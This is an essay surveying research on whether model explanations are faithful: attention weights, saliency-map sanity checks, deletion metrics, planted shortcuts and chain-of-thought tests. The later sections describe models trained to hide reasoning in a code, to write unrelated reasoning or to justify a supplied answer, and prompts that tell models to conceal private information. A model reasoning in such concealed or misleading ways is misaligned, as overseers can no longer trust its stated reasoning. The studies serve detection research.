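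The second test did refute one interpretation of attention heatmaps. A heatmap accurately records how the model averaged its vectors, but people took it to mean that the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction, so that the prediction would have been different if the model had attended to other words. For many texts, this is false, at least with the rest of the model held fixed. The refutation holds even though Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, because the claim is about what would happen if the weights were different.

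In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith chose to test a weaker claim, that attention shows which *vectors* matter, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Even so, Bibal and colleagues report that removing the vectors attention ranked highest changed the model's decision less often than removing those gradients ranked highest. They also describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained classifiers to rely on gendered words while penalising attention to them. The classifiers kept using the words, but the heatmaps no longer showed it, and people who saw the heatmaps wrongly believed that the models were unbiased. So a word with little attention can still have a large influence, at least in a model trained to give that word little attention.

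Jacovi and Goldberg consider refutations like these too easy to be useful, and they list five papers from 2019 alone that show attention isn't strictly faithful. More are bound to follow, because there are only 1,140 ways to highlight three words in a sentence of twenty. If a model processes such sentences in more than 1,140 different ways, some of them must share a heatmap. If a method can only be judged "faithful" or "unfaithful", every method will eventually be called unfaithful, and that verdict will hide the difference between the results for diabetes and film reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

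Jain and Wiegreffe ended up close to this position. They agree that attention in the older networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and the model. They also think attention is no longer very useful for explaining individual outputs. Current language models are transformers, which apply attention many times. Jain and Wiegreffe count about 160,000 attention patterns in a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA for an input of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

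Some researchers still use attention to explain individual predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter to justify using attention to show which sentences of a legal case mattered, and tests this by deleting the highest-ranked sentences. *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026) reviews 191 studies and finds that recent ones still conflict on whether attention weights are faithful. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) also calls the question contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly tested classifiers rather than models that generate text.

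## Heatmaps: tests that random noise can pass and test settings can decide

The dispute about attention was over whether two failed tests should count. For most other heatmap methods, the bigger problem is that passing a test is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Researchers usually scramble the model and check whether the heatmap changes, or delete the highlighted parts of the input and check whether the model's output changes. Random heatmaps get excellent scores on the scrambling test and sometimes get the best scores on deletion tests.

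### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the scrambling test for image classifiers, whose heatmaps give each pixel a score. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change when random numbers replace those weights. For example, a model that computes 3*a* − *b* has the gradient heatmap (3, −1). If its weights become 0.2 and 0.7, the heatmap becomes (0.2, 0.7), so the gradient method passes.

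The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, recomputed the heatmap and measured how similar it was to the original. Then they randomised the next block of layers as well, and so on for 17 steps, until the whole network was random. In a separate test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone.

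| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the pixel | Heatmap changes |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map | Heatmap changes |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Almost no change |
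| Gradient × Input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Depends on whether signs count |
| Integrated Gradients | Similar, but with gradients averaged between a blank image and the real one | Depends on whether signs count |

Guided Backprop failed on a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays. For one X-ray, its heatmaps for the trained network and for a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

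For the last two methods in the table, the result depends on whether the comparison takes the sign of the scores into account. In the heatmap for a photograph of a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. The old and new heatmaps remained similar when the comparison ignored sign, but their correlation dropped to zero almost immediately when it included sign. The outline survives because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of zero, so they score zero, and the digit stands out even if the gradient is random.

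In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. A heatmap that explains how a network connects images to labels should look quite different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. Gradient heatmaps did change substantially, but Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0.

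They also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that marks sharp transitions in an image. It uses no model or training data, yet its output looked very similar to some of the heatmaps. Someone who sees a bird's outline lit up will easily believe that the network relied on the bird.

### How much the test was meant to show

Adebayo and colleagues designed the test to reject methods. If a heatmap doesn't respond to something that a task depends on, such as the weights when debugging a model, the method is unsuitable for that task. They didn't claim that a method that passes is faithful. They called their tests "sanity checks" and hoped the work would be a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

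Later descriptions of the test often make stronger claims about what it shows. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write that a bigger change in the heatmap indicates a better explanation. The original test checks whether the heatmap depends on the weights at all, so using the size of the change to measure quality needs a separate argument. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, complain that people overestimate the test and use it as the only criterion for choosing a method.

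Hedström and colleagues are more careful when they report their own results. All the methods they tested changed to some degree, so they conclude that all of them pass "the binary test of sensitivity to model parameters", which is as much as the test supports.

Other researchers run the randomisation check but base their main claims on other evidence. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, proposed h-Shap, which divides an image into quarters, discards the quarters that don't contribute to the output and divides the rest again. They ran the check on one network, but they base their claim that h-Shap is more accurate than its rivals on how well its heatmaps overlap with the objects that define the labels, which were crosses among other shapes, infected blood cells and green traffic lights. The network trained to detect crosses was right more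 than 99% of the time, so it very probably used the crosses. The traffic-light network was right about 95% of the time, and it could have relied partly on something that tends to accompany a green light, such as moving cars. If it did, a heatmap confined to the light would score well but omit part of what the network used.

### Noise gets the best score

The randomisation test needs a measure of how similar two heatmaps are. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Binder and colleagues point out that one of its factors is

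*(2 × covariance + c) ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + c)*,

where A and B are matching patches of the two heatmaps and *c* is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and *c* is 0.01. If the patches have a covariance of 0.5, this factor is about 0.5. If they are independent noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is only 0.005. Low similarity is what the test rewards, so a method that ignores the model and draws random scores gets a nearly perfect result.

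Adebayo and colleagues had measured this. They compared pairs of random heatmaps to learn what a low value of their similarity measures looked like, and found an SSIM of 0.00023 for one kind of noise. With a score that low, random noise passes the test.

Requiring a method to give the same heatmap twice for the same image and model would exclude fresh noise, but it would not exclude a random number generator that uses the model's weights as its seed. This procedure always produces the same heatmap for the same model, and a completely different one when the weights change. Its heatmaps depend on the weights but are still useless as explanations.

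Real methods can benefit from noise too. In deep networks, gradients vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they statistically resemble noise. Binder and colleagues argue that this helps explain why gradient heatmaps score so well on the test. They also argue that the test can't separate the effect of randomising the model from the amount of noise in the heatmap.

### When a faithful heatmap should stay the same

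A heatmap that changes less may be more faithful. Adebayo and colleagues randomised from the output downwards, so the lower layers stayed intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, whether the upper weights are trained or random. A faithful heatmap must therefore give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this when they randomised the upper layers of a network called VGG-16. Grass and water remained unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face still stood out.

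Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of signals is at least five times as strong as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a neuron with random weights is at most about 6%.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, its scores for 1,000 categories still correlated with the originals. The model had not changed much, so a faithful heatmap shouldn't have changed much either. A method could do better on the test by adding noise, but this would make it less faithful.

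These arguments matter more because other tests disagree with the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and blurred the regions that each method ranked highest. Guided Backprop, which does so badly on the randomisation test, found regions that mattered substantially more to the output than those found by the gradient, Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients. They admit that blurring isn't a perfect test, because a partly blurred photograph is also somewhat implausible and other alterations would give different results. They recommend using the randomisation test only to detect whether randomising the weights has any effect, not to choose between methods that pass.

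### The choice of images can reverse the verdict

Guided Backprop's failure also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. With nothing else in the image, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit. If so, the two heatmaps should look alike, and their similarity is not evidence for or against the method.

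They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what it sees. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from the first group. It reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backprop's heatmap for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its heatmap for a random network highlighted both photographs. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, and Guided Backprop highlighted what each network had learned to identify.

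Yona and Greenfeld present these results through example heatmaps, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues warned against. But such evidence is safer here because the task is designed so that the network can't succeed without using the relevant object. The examples refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on what the model has learned, but not the narrower claim that its heatmaps do little to distinguish a trained network from a random one on ordinary photographs with one central object. This limitation is still a serious drawback for someone debugging a network that classifies such photographs.

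Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both pass on the new tasks, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be "too weak a necessary condition" to tell methods apart.

### Two attempts to repair the test

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the problems with noise and layer order. Their first version of the test, Smooth MPRT, adds a little noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting heatmaps before comparing them, so that random variation cancels out. It also randomises the network from the bottom up. As expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, averaging worsened the scores of gradient methods most, because their heatmaps for the trained and randomised networks were more similar than they had seemed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

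The other version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two heatmaps directly. It randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the heatmap becomes more disorderly:

*score = (complexity after − complexity before) ÷ complexity before*.

Complexity here is the entropy of the heatmap's scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over their range. Pure noise is about equally complex before and after, so its test result should be around zero instead of the top mark.

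This lowered the score of random heatmaps but didn't always put them last. In some settings, three real methods ranked slightly below noise. One of them, GradCAM, had passed the original test. The rankings also changed a great deal. The original test had favoured the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient heatmaps over noisy copies of an image, but Guided Backprop now ranked above both.

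Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the original test and the new versions were. Slightly disturbing the image or the weights should barely change a reliable test's results, and disturbing them a lot should change the results clearly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 comparisons. In every comparison, one of the new versions had the highest average, with scores between 0.55 and 0.74, though not all the differences were statistically significant. These scores are evidence that the new versions are more consistent, but they don't measure how often a test passes unfaithful methods, which even a perfectly consistent test could do. Hedström and colleagues also say that no single measure is enough to judge an explanation.

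### One word, two opposite scores

Deletion tests change the input but not the model. The two most common for text, both from DeYoung and colleagues, are sufficiency, which keeps only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness, which deletes them. The two tests give conflicting results when only "superb" is highlighted in "a superb, moving film", and a classifier with a simple rule shows how large the conflict can be.

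Suppose a classifier is 0.9 confident that a review is negative if it contains "awful" or "terrible", and 0.1 confident otherwise. The classifier reads the review "an awful film with a terrible script".

| Highlighted words | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| "awful", "terrible" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
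| "film" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| The whole review | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

Highlighting only "awful" gets a perfect score on sufficiency and the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, where it ties with "film", a word the classifier ignores. If the classifier needed *both* words to call a review negative, "awful" alone would get 0.8 on both measures, the worst score for sufficiency and the best for comprehensiveness. The heatmap is the same in both cases, but the scores differ because the models combine the words differently.

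Highlighting both words scores well on both measures, but so does highlighting the whole review, which explains nothing. Researchers therefore have to compare highlights of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

### A proof with three winners

Such conflicts can arise even without artificial either-or rules. Shanklin and colleagues use a fairly well-behaved model in their proof of opposite rankings. It has four input features and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Adding a feature never lowers the score. Deleting one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

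Infidelity is used alongside sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In this example, it squares the difference between each feature's heatmap score and the drop caused by deleting that feature, then averages the four results. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two highest-scoring features.

| Heatmap scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
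|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each heatmap scores best on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of deleting each feature individually, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20, because feature 1 matters mostly in combination with features 3 and 4, so the heatmap comes last on the other two measures.

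The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with real models. It also shows that the three measures can't be treated as rough estimates of a single quantity. Each correctly measures a different property, so more data would not make them agree. A researcher has to decide which property matters, and Shanklin and colleagues would base that decision on what the explanation is for.

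### The way of removing words decides the winner

Even within one measure, there are several ways to remove a word. Ju and colleagues compared three heatmap methods on a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews with 86.4% accuracy:

- Leave-one-out (LOO), another name for occlusion, deletes the word it is scoring.
- Marg replaces the word with other words that would fit the context, weighted by how likely BERT considers them.
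- HEDGE splits the sentence into smaller and smaller phrases, and scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with a blank padding symbol.

They removed 20% of the words and used two measures. AOPC is the average drop in confidence, and AUC is the area under the curve of confidence as more words are removed. When the highest-scoring words are removed, a good heatmap should have a high AOPC and a low AUC. In the last column of the table, Ju and colleagues instead padded the *lowest*-scoring words, so confidence should stay high if the heatmap is good.

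| Method | AOPC, top words deleted (high is good) | AUC, top words deleted (low is good) | AOPC, top words replaced (high is good) | AUC, top words replaced (low is good) | AUC, bottom words padded (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.984** |

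Each method scores best when the test removes words the way the method does. LOO scores best when the test deletes words, Marg when it replaces them, and HEDGE when it pads them. Ju and colleagues explain that a deletion test is itself a heatmap method. A test that deletes a single word and records the drop in confidence is identical to LOO, so no other method can score higher on it than LOO. A high score on such a test shows that two heatmap methods agree, much as the correlation test for attention did.

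HEDGE is a less clear-cut case than the other two, because Ju and colleagues changed both how they removed words and which words they removed. They switched from removing important words to removing unimportant ones, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. HEDGE came last on all four of the other measures. One of these, AOPC with deleted words, was the measure used in the paper that introduced HEDGE, so HEDGE's developers had not simply picked the test that suited it best. The experiment shows that researchers could choose a test that makes their own method win, but not that they usually do.

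### When random deletion wins

A deletion test should at least distinguish a heatmap from a random choice of words, but *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that it often can't. In one example, a model that detects security vulnerabilities in code classified a snippet as vulnerable with 100% confidence. Deleting the 20% of the code that the gradient method ranked highest lowered this confidence by 72.33 percentage points, and deleting the top 20% from Integrated Gradients lowered it by 72.39 points. Deleting a random 20% lowered it more, by 88.13 points.

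This was a single snippet, but the same thing happened on whole datasets. On MNIST, a collection of simple handwritten digits, the tests separated the ten methods well. But on two collections of more complex colour images, for most of the methods, deleting random pixels lowered the model's confidence more than deleting the pixels the method chose. The problem was milder for text and security tasks, though it reappeared with Android malware and the vulnerability detector.

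He and colleagues think the altered inputs cause the problem. If a model was trained only on complete photographs, deleting a tenth of an image's pixels may affect its output through the damage itself as well as the loss of information. To check this, they ran a program that detects inputs unlike the training data. It flagged 10.15% of the original images in one of the colour collections, but 64.24% of those with the top pixels deleted. When they pasted the top pixels onto a black background, which is similar to a sufficiency test, it flagged 99.99%.

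The type of damage probably matters too. Important pixels often lie close together, so deleting them leaves a hole in an otherwise normal picture, while random deletion scatters specks over the whole image. In code, scattered deletions leave hardly any line intact. If this is why random deletion wins, a heatmap method that loses to it hasn't necessarily chosen the wrong features. It may have lost because the test wrongly assumes that confidence falls only when the model loses information it was using.

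A *win* over random deletion is hard to interpret for the same reason. A method could cause a bigger drop by choosing features whose removal distorts the input more, whether or not the model relied on them.

### What a top score supports

If a method comes first in a deletion test, the result supports a statement such as "Of the five methods compared, this one chose the words whose deletion lowered this classifier's confidence most, on average, over these 2,000 reviews." This can be useful, for example, to someone who wants to know which words to delete to change the classifier's verdict. Concluding that the method is the most *faithful* of the five also requires assuming that deletion is the right way to remove words, that the model handles the altered reviews normally, and that the words' effect when deleted reflects their role in the original verdict.

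DeYoung and colleagues kept their claims close to what their measures support. They presented sufficiency and comprehensiveness as reasonable ways to compare "specific aspects of interpretability" and called measuring faithfulness "a topic ripe for additional research".

After showing that random deletion defeats the usual tests, He and colleagues designed three new ones and concluded from the results that Integrated Gradients and a smoothed variant of it have "high faithfulness". For two of the tests, they trained an image classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. In one, they followed the network during training, expecting a good heatmap to highlight more of the square as the network learned to respond to it. In the other, they showed the trained network a growing portion of the square. The third test used no square and checked whether the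 heatmaps stabilized as the network's training did. Each test scored a method by the correlation between the change in the network and the change in the heatmaps.

These tests don't delete anything, and the square gives researchers some idea of what the network is using. But a correlation measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together. If a heatmap's coverage of the square grew linearly with the network's response, from 1% to 2%, the correlation would be 1, even though the heatmap missed nearly the whole square.

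The new tests can also disagree. In He and colleagues' illustrative examples, the plain gradient had a correlation of 0.979 in the test that followed the network during training and −0.880 in the test with a growing square. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.82 over the three tests on handwritten digits and 0.62 on one of the colour image collections, and it did not do well on a detector of malicious PDF files. These results support preferring Integrated Gradients to most of its rivals on the image classifiers tested, but they don't establish that its heatmaps are highly faithful, because nobody knows how many unfaithful methods would have done as well.

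## Models with known answers: how far they supply the missing ground truth

The best objection to the argument so far is that researchers can make their own ground truth by using models with known answers. The white square from He and colleagues was a simple case of this. If researchers partly know how a model reasons, they can mark explanations right or wrong and check whether a faithfulness test catches the wrong ones.

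### A planted shortcut

Classifiers often learn shortcuts. BERT models trained on IMDb film reviews, for example, largely ignore the text of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want a heatmap to reveal this. To find out which heatmap methods would, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts of their own. They used symbols such as #0 and #1, which never occur in the real data, in three ways:

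- **Single symbol:** #0 makes the label negative and #1 makes it positive.
- **Symbol in context:** #0 and #1 work in the same way, but only if another special symbol is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both symbols are in the text, and the one that comes first decides the label.

To make a training example for the ordered pair, they took a real review, chose an order for the two symbols at random, inserted them at random positions and set the label to match the order. "A superb, moving film" might become "a #0 superb, moving #1 film" with the label "negative". These examples made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-symbol shortcuts, they also put one symbol into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so the model would not treat every text with a symbol as a special case.

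To confirm that the model relied on the shortcut, they trained one model on the mixed data and another on only the original data, then tested both on reviews that all contained the shortcut. The first model was right at least 99.7% of the time and the second 50%, which is chance. The other words in these reviews therefore didn't help predict the label, so the first model must have used the symbols. Its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so it still worked as a normal classifier.

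A good heatmap should therefore rank the symbols highest. Bastings and colleagues measured precision. For a two-symbol shortcut, this is the share of the two top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. The table shows the results for sentences from film reviews. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
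|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | **0.99** | **0.99** | **1.00** |
| Gradient (mean) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × Input | **1.00** | 0.76 | **0.92** | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients (zero baseline) | **1.00** | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | **1.00** | **0.84** | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

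When the shortcut is an ordered pair, Gradient × Input is the best method on the LSTM but ties for the worst on BERT. Its performance also depends on the type of shortcut. On the LSTM, it always finds a single symbol, but its precision drops to 0.35 for a symbol in context on full-length IMDb reviews. A researcher who tested only the single symbol would have wrongly concluded that the method was perfect.

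The first two rows differ only in how they turn a gradient into a score. The gradient has one number for each number in the word's vector. If the gradient's numbers are 3 and −3, its length (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 4.2, but their mean is zero. Bastings and colleagues say this explains why another group, which used the mean, found a planted symbol only 12–13% of the time.

An unfaithful method can still pass this test. A procedure that highlights anything starting with "#" would score 1.00 in every column without using the model. This procedure is easy to catch by running it on the second model. That model never learned the shortcut, so the symbols shouldn't dominate its heatmaps.

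### Simulated images

A network that looks for one symbol is simple to explain. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) examines networks with more complicated reasoning. Its images are black squares with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, giving 12 combinations. The researchers chose a rule, labelled the images by it, trained a network and checked its accuracy on new images of every combination. They could also confirm which objects affected the output by generating images that differed in only one object.

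One simple rule was to answer 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. One of the complex rules was:

- If the small box is present, answer 1 if the large box is present too, and 0 if not.
- If the small box is absent, answer 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

A heatmap succeeded if more than half of its total score fell on the objects that the rule made relevant. With simple rules, most methods succeeded on average. The plain gradient didn't, although it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling test. With the five complex rules, only one variant of one method succeeded on every combination of objects, and only for one rule. Integrated Gradients, among the best methods, highlighted almost every object whatever the rule was, so a user couldn't have told from the heatmaps which rule the network was following.

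Even here, the answer key is simplified. When the small box is absent, the key for the complex rule above marks only the letter as relevant. But the network uses the letter because the box is absent, and a heatmap can't highlight an absent object.

### Testing the tests

Known answers can also show how good a faithfulness test is. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, defined the diagnosticity of a measure *F* as

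*D(F) = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)*,

where *u* and *v* are two explanations of the same output. A perfect measure has a diagnosticity of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

To estimate a measure's diagnosticity, researchers need pairs of explanations in which they know which one is more faithful. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox, because nobody can guarantee that while the measurement of faithfulness is in dispute. They instead paired a heatmap from a real method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, with a heatmap of random numbers, since the real one is very likely to be more faithful. With 8,000 pairs per dataset, average diagnosticity for BERT was 77% for comprehensiveness and 74% for sufficiency. It was only 8% for a measure that checks whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class. Deleting one word rarely does, so this measure usually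 gives both heatmaps the same score, and a tie counts as a miss.

A real heatmap should be easy to tell from random numbers, but comprehensiveness failed to score the real heatmap higher in 23% of pairs. The result can also vary a lot between studies. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), a normalised version of comprehensiveness averaged 0.394, and a new version that makes more use of the importance scores averaged 0.529.

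Random words don't make a believable free-text explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited what models know instead. For example, when asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, a model with the correct facts answers two. A model edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture also answers two, but for a different reason. The explanation "grape and kiwifruit are fruits" is therefore faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second. For the first model, a good measure should score that explanation above "countertop and kiwifruit are fruits".

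The main experiments edited the model only through a prompt that gave it new facts and told it to use them. The explanations were also synthetic, written to match the edits. The table shows the diagnosticity of five measures for chains of thought on two small models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2.

| Measure | What it does | Fact-checking (Qwen / Gemma) | Counting (Qwen / Gemma) | Multi-step questions (Qwen / Gemma) |
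|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts off a third of the reasoning | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error in the reasoning | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
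| CC-SHAP | Compares which input words influenced the answer and the reasoning | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure. Across four tasks, it did significantly better than a coin toss in five of eight comparisons, but usually not by much. The filler-token measure looks excellent for Qwen on fact-checking, but it did much worse than a coin toss for Gemma on the same task. Sun cites Zaman and Srivastava's results in calling faithfulness an "open validation problem".

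On the fourth task, analogies between cities and countries, CC-SHAP reached 0.939 for Gemma. This is the highest figure in the main results, but the edits to the model probably didn't work. If they didn't, the labels may be wrong, and agreeing with them wouldn't show that CC-SHAP is a good measure. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring how likely each explanation was under the edited model, on the premise that the faithful one in each pair should be more likely. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but under half of the analogy pairs.

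For explanations written after the answer, the test that inserts a word and looks for it in the explanation scored 0.000 on every task. The test gives only a yes or a no, so it can easily give the faithful and unfaithful explanations the same result, and a tie counts as a miss. A score of 0.000 therefore doesn't mean that the test always favours the unfaithful explanation. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the filler-token measure into a yes-or-no test, its score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

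Diagnosticity is related to the false-pass rate but differs from it. Suppose a measure gives every faithful explanation 0.9 and every unfaithful one 0.8. Its diagnosticity is 1, but if the passing threshold is 0.7, every unfaithful explanation passes. With edited models, researchers can measure the false-pass rate directly once they have chosen a threshold. But if a measure scores faithful and unfaithful explanations alike, a pass is uninformative at any threshold.

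### How recent benchmarks justify their labels

Several papers from 2026 label chains of thought as unfaithful based on how the researchers produced them. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to have one of three faults. One version wrote its reasoning in a code. Another wrote reasoning about an unrelated problem before giving its answer. A third had the correct answer in its prompt and wrote a justification for it.

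They then tried three measures, one aimed at each fault. The measure for the third fault, necessity, compares the probability of the answer with the reasoning (*p*) and without it (*q*):

*necessity = (log p − log q) ÷ −(log p + log q)*.

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, necessity is about 0.91. If both are 0.9, necessity is zero, which suggests that the model didn't need the reasoning. Each measure detected the fault it was designed to detect, although the signal for coded reasoning tended to weaken later in training.

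Liu and colleagues justify the label for the third version by saying that the reasoning is after-the-fact "by design", since the model already has the answer. But having the answer only makes the reasoning unnecessary, and the model could still work through the problem. The test is also easy, because the prompt still contains the answer when the researchers remove the reasoning, so any model that can copy a number would get a necessity close to zero. The other two measures are matched almost as closely to the faults they are meant to detect. One rewords the text, which breaks a code, and the other swaps in reasoning about an unrelated problem, which the second version had already learned to write. These results therefore show that the measures can detect extreme cases, but give little indication of how often they would miss a subtler one.

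Liu and colleagues write that there is "no oracle" for whether reasoning is healthy, so they treat the model before the harmful training as the healthy reference. They also acknowledge that finding none of the three faults doesn't show that a chain of thought is perfectly faithful.

Other benchmarks hide a cue instead of training a fault into the model. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) gives models private information and tells them not to acknowledge it in their reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses questions that hint at a randomly chosen option, on the grounds that the source of unfaithfulness is "planted and known". The cue is known, but a model may ignore it, so the ground-truth label also requires evidence that the cue affected the answer.

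*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a test that doesn't require knowing how the model reasons. The model first produces a structured intermediate step, from which a fixed program can compute the answer. The researchers then change that step and check whether the model's answer changes to the one the program computes from the new step. This tests whether the model uses the step, but it doesn't identify what else the model uses.

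The alternative is to have people label the reasoning, which brings back the problem that people judge plausibility rather than faithfulness. Human labels can also be poorly documented. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that one benchmark's documentation and data disagreed about what its four label codes meant. The labels seem to have been fine, but the researchers had to work out their meaning from the data.

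### What carries over to ordinary models

When researchers plant a shortcut in a model, they know one feature the model relies on, but not how the rest of its process works. Bastings and colleagues' BERT model uses the tokens #0 and #1 when they are present, but it also classifies ordinary film reviews with about 93% accuracy, and nobody knows how it does that. A heatmap method could therefore correctly show how the model uses "#0" and still be wrong about how it uses an ordinary word like "superb".

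Researchers can plant more than one dependence. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on choices between options with five attributes. A choice between two flats, for instance, might depend on price and size. The researchers set each attribute's weight at random and never stated it in the training data. The weights the models then used correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 and 0.50. Untrained models' answers had almost no correlation with those weights, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense.

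That is good evidence that the reports contain real information about the models' choices, but not that the models observe themselves choosing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training might also have taught them a fact about their own preferences, which they later recall without monitoring the decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked inside models with planted preferences and found that the decision and the report shared more internal structure in models whose reports were accurate. The paper limits this claim to its "restricted setting".

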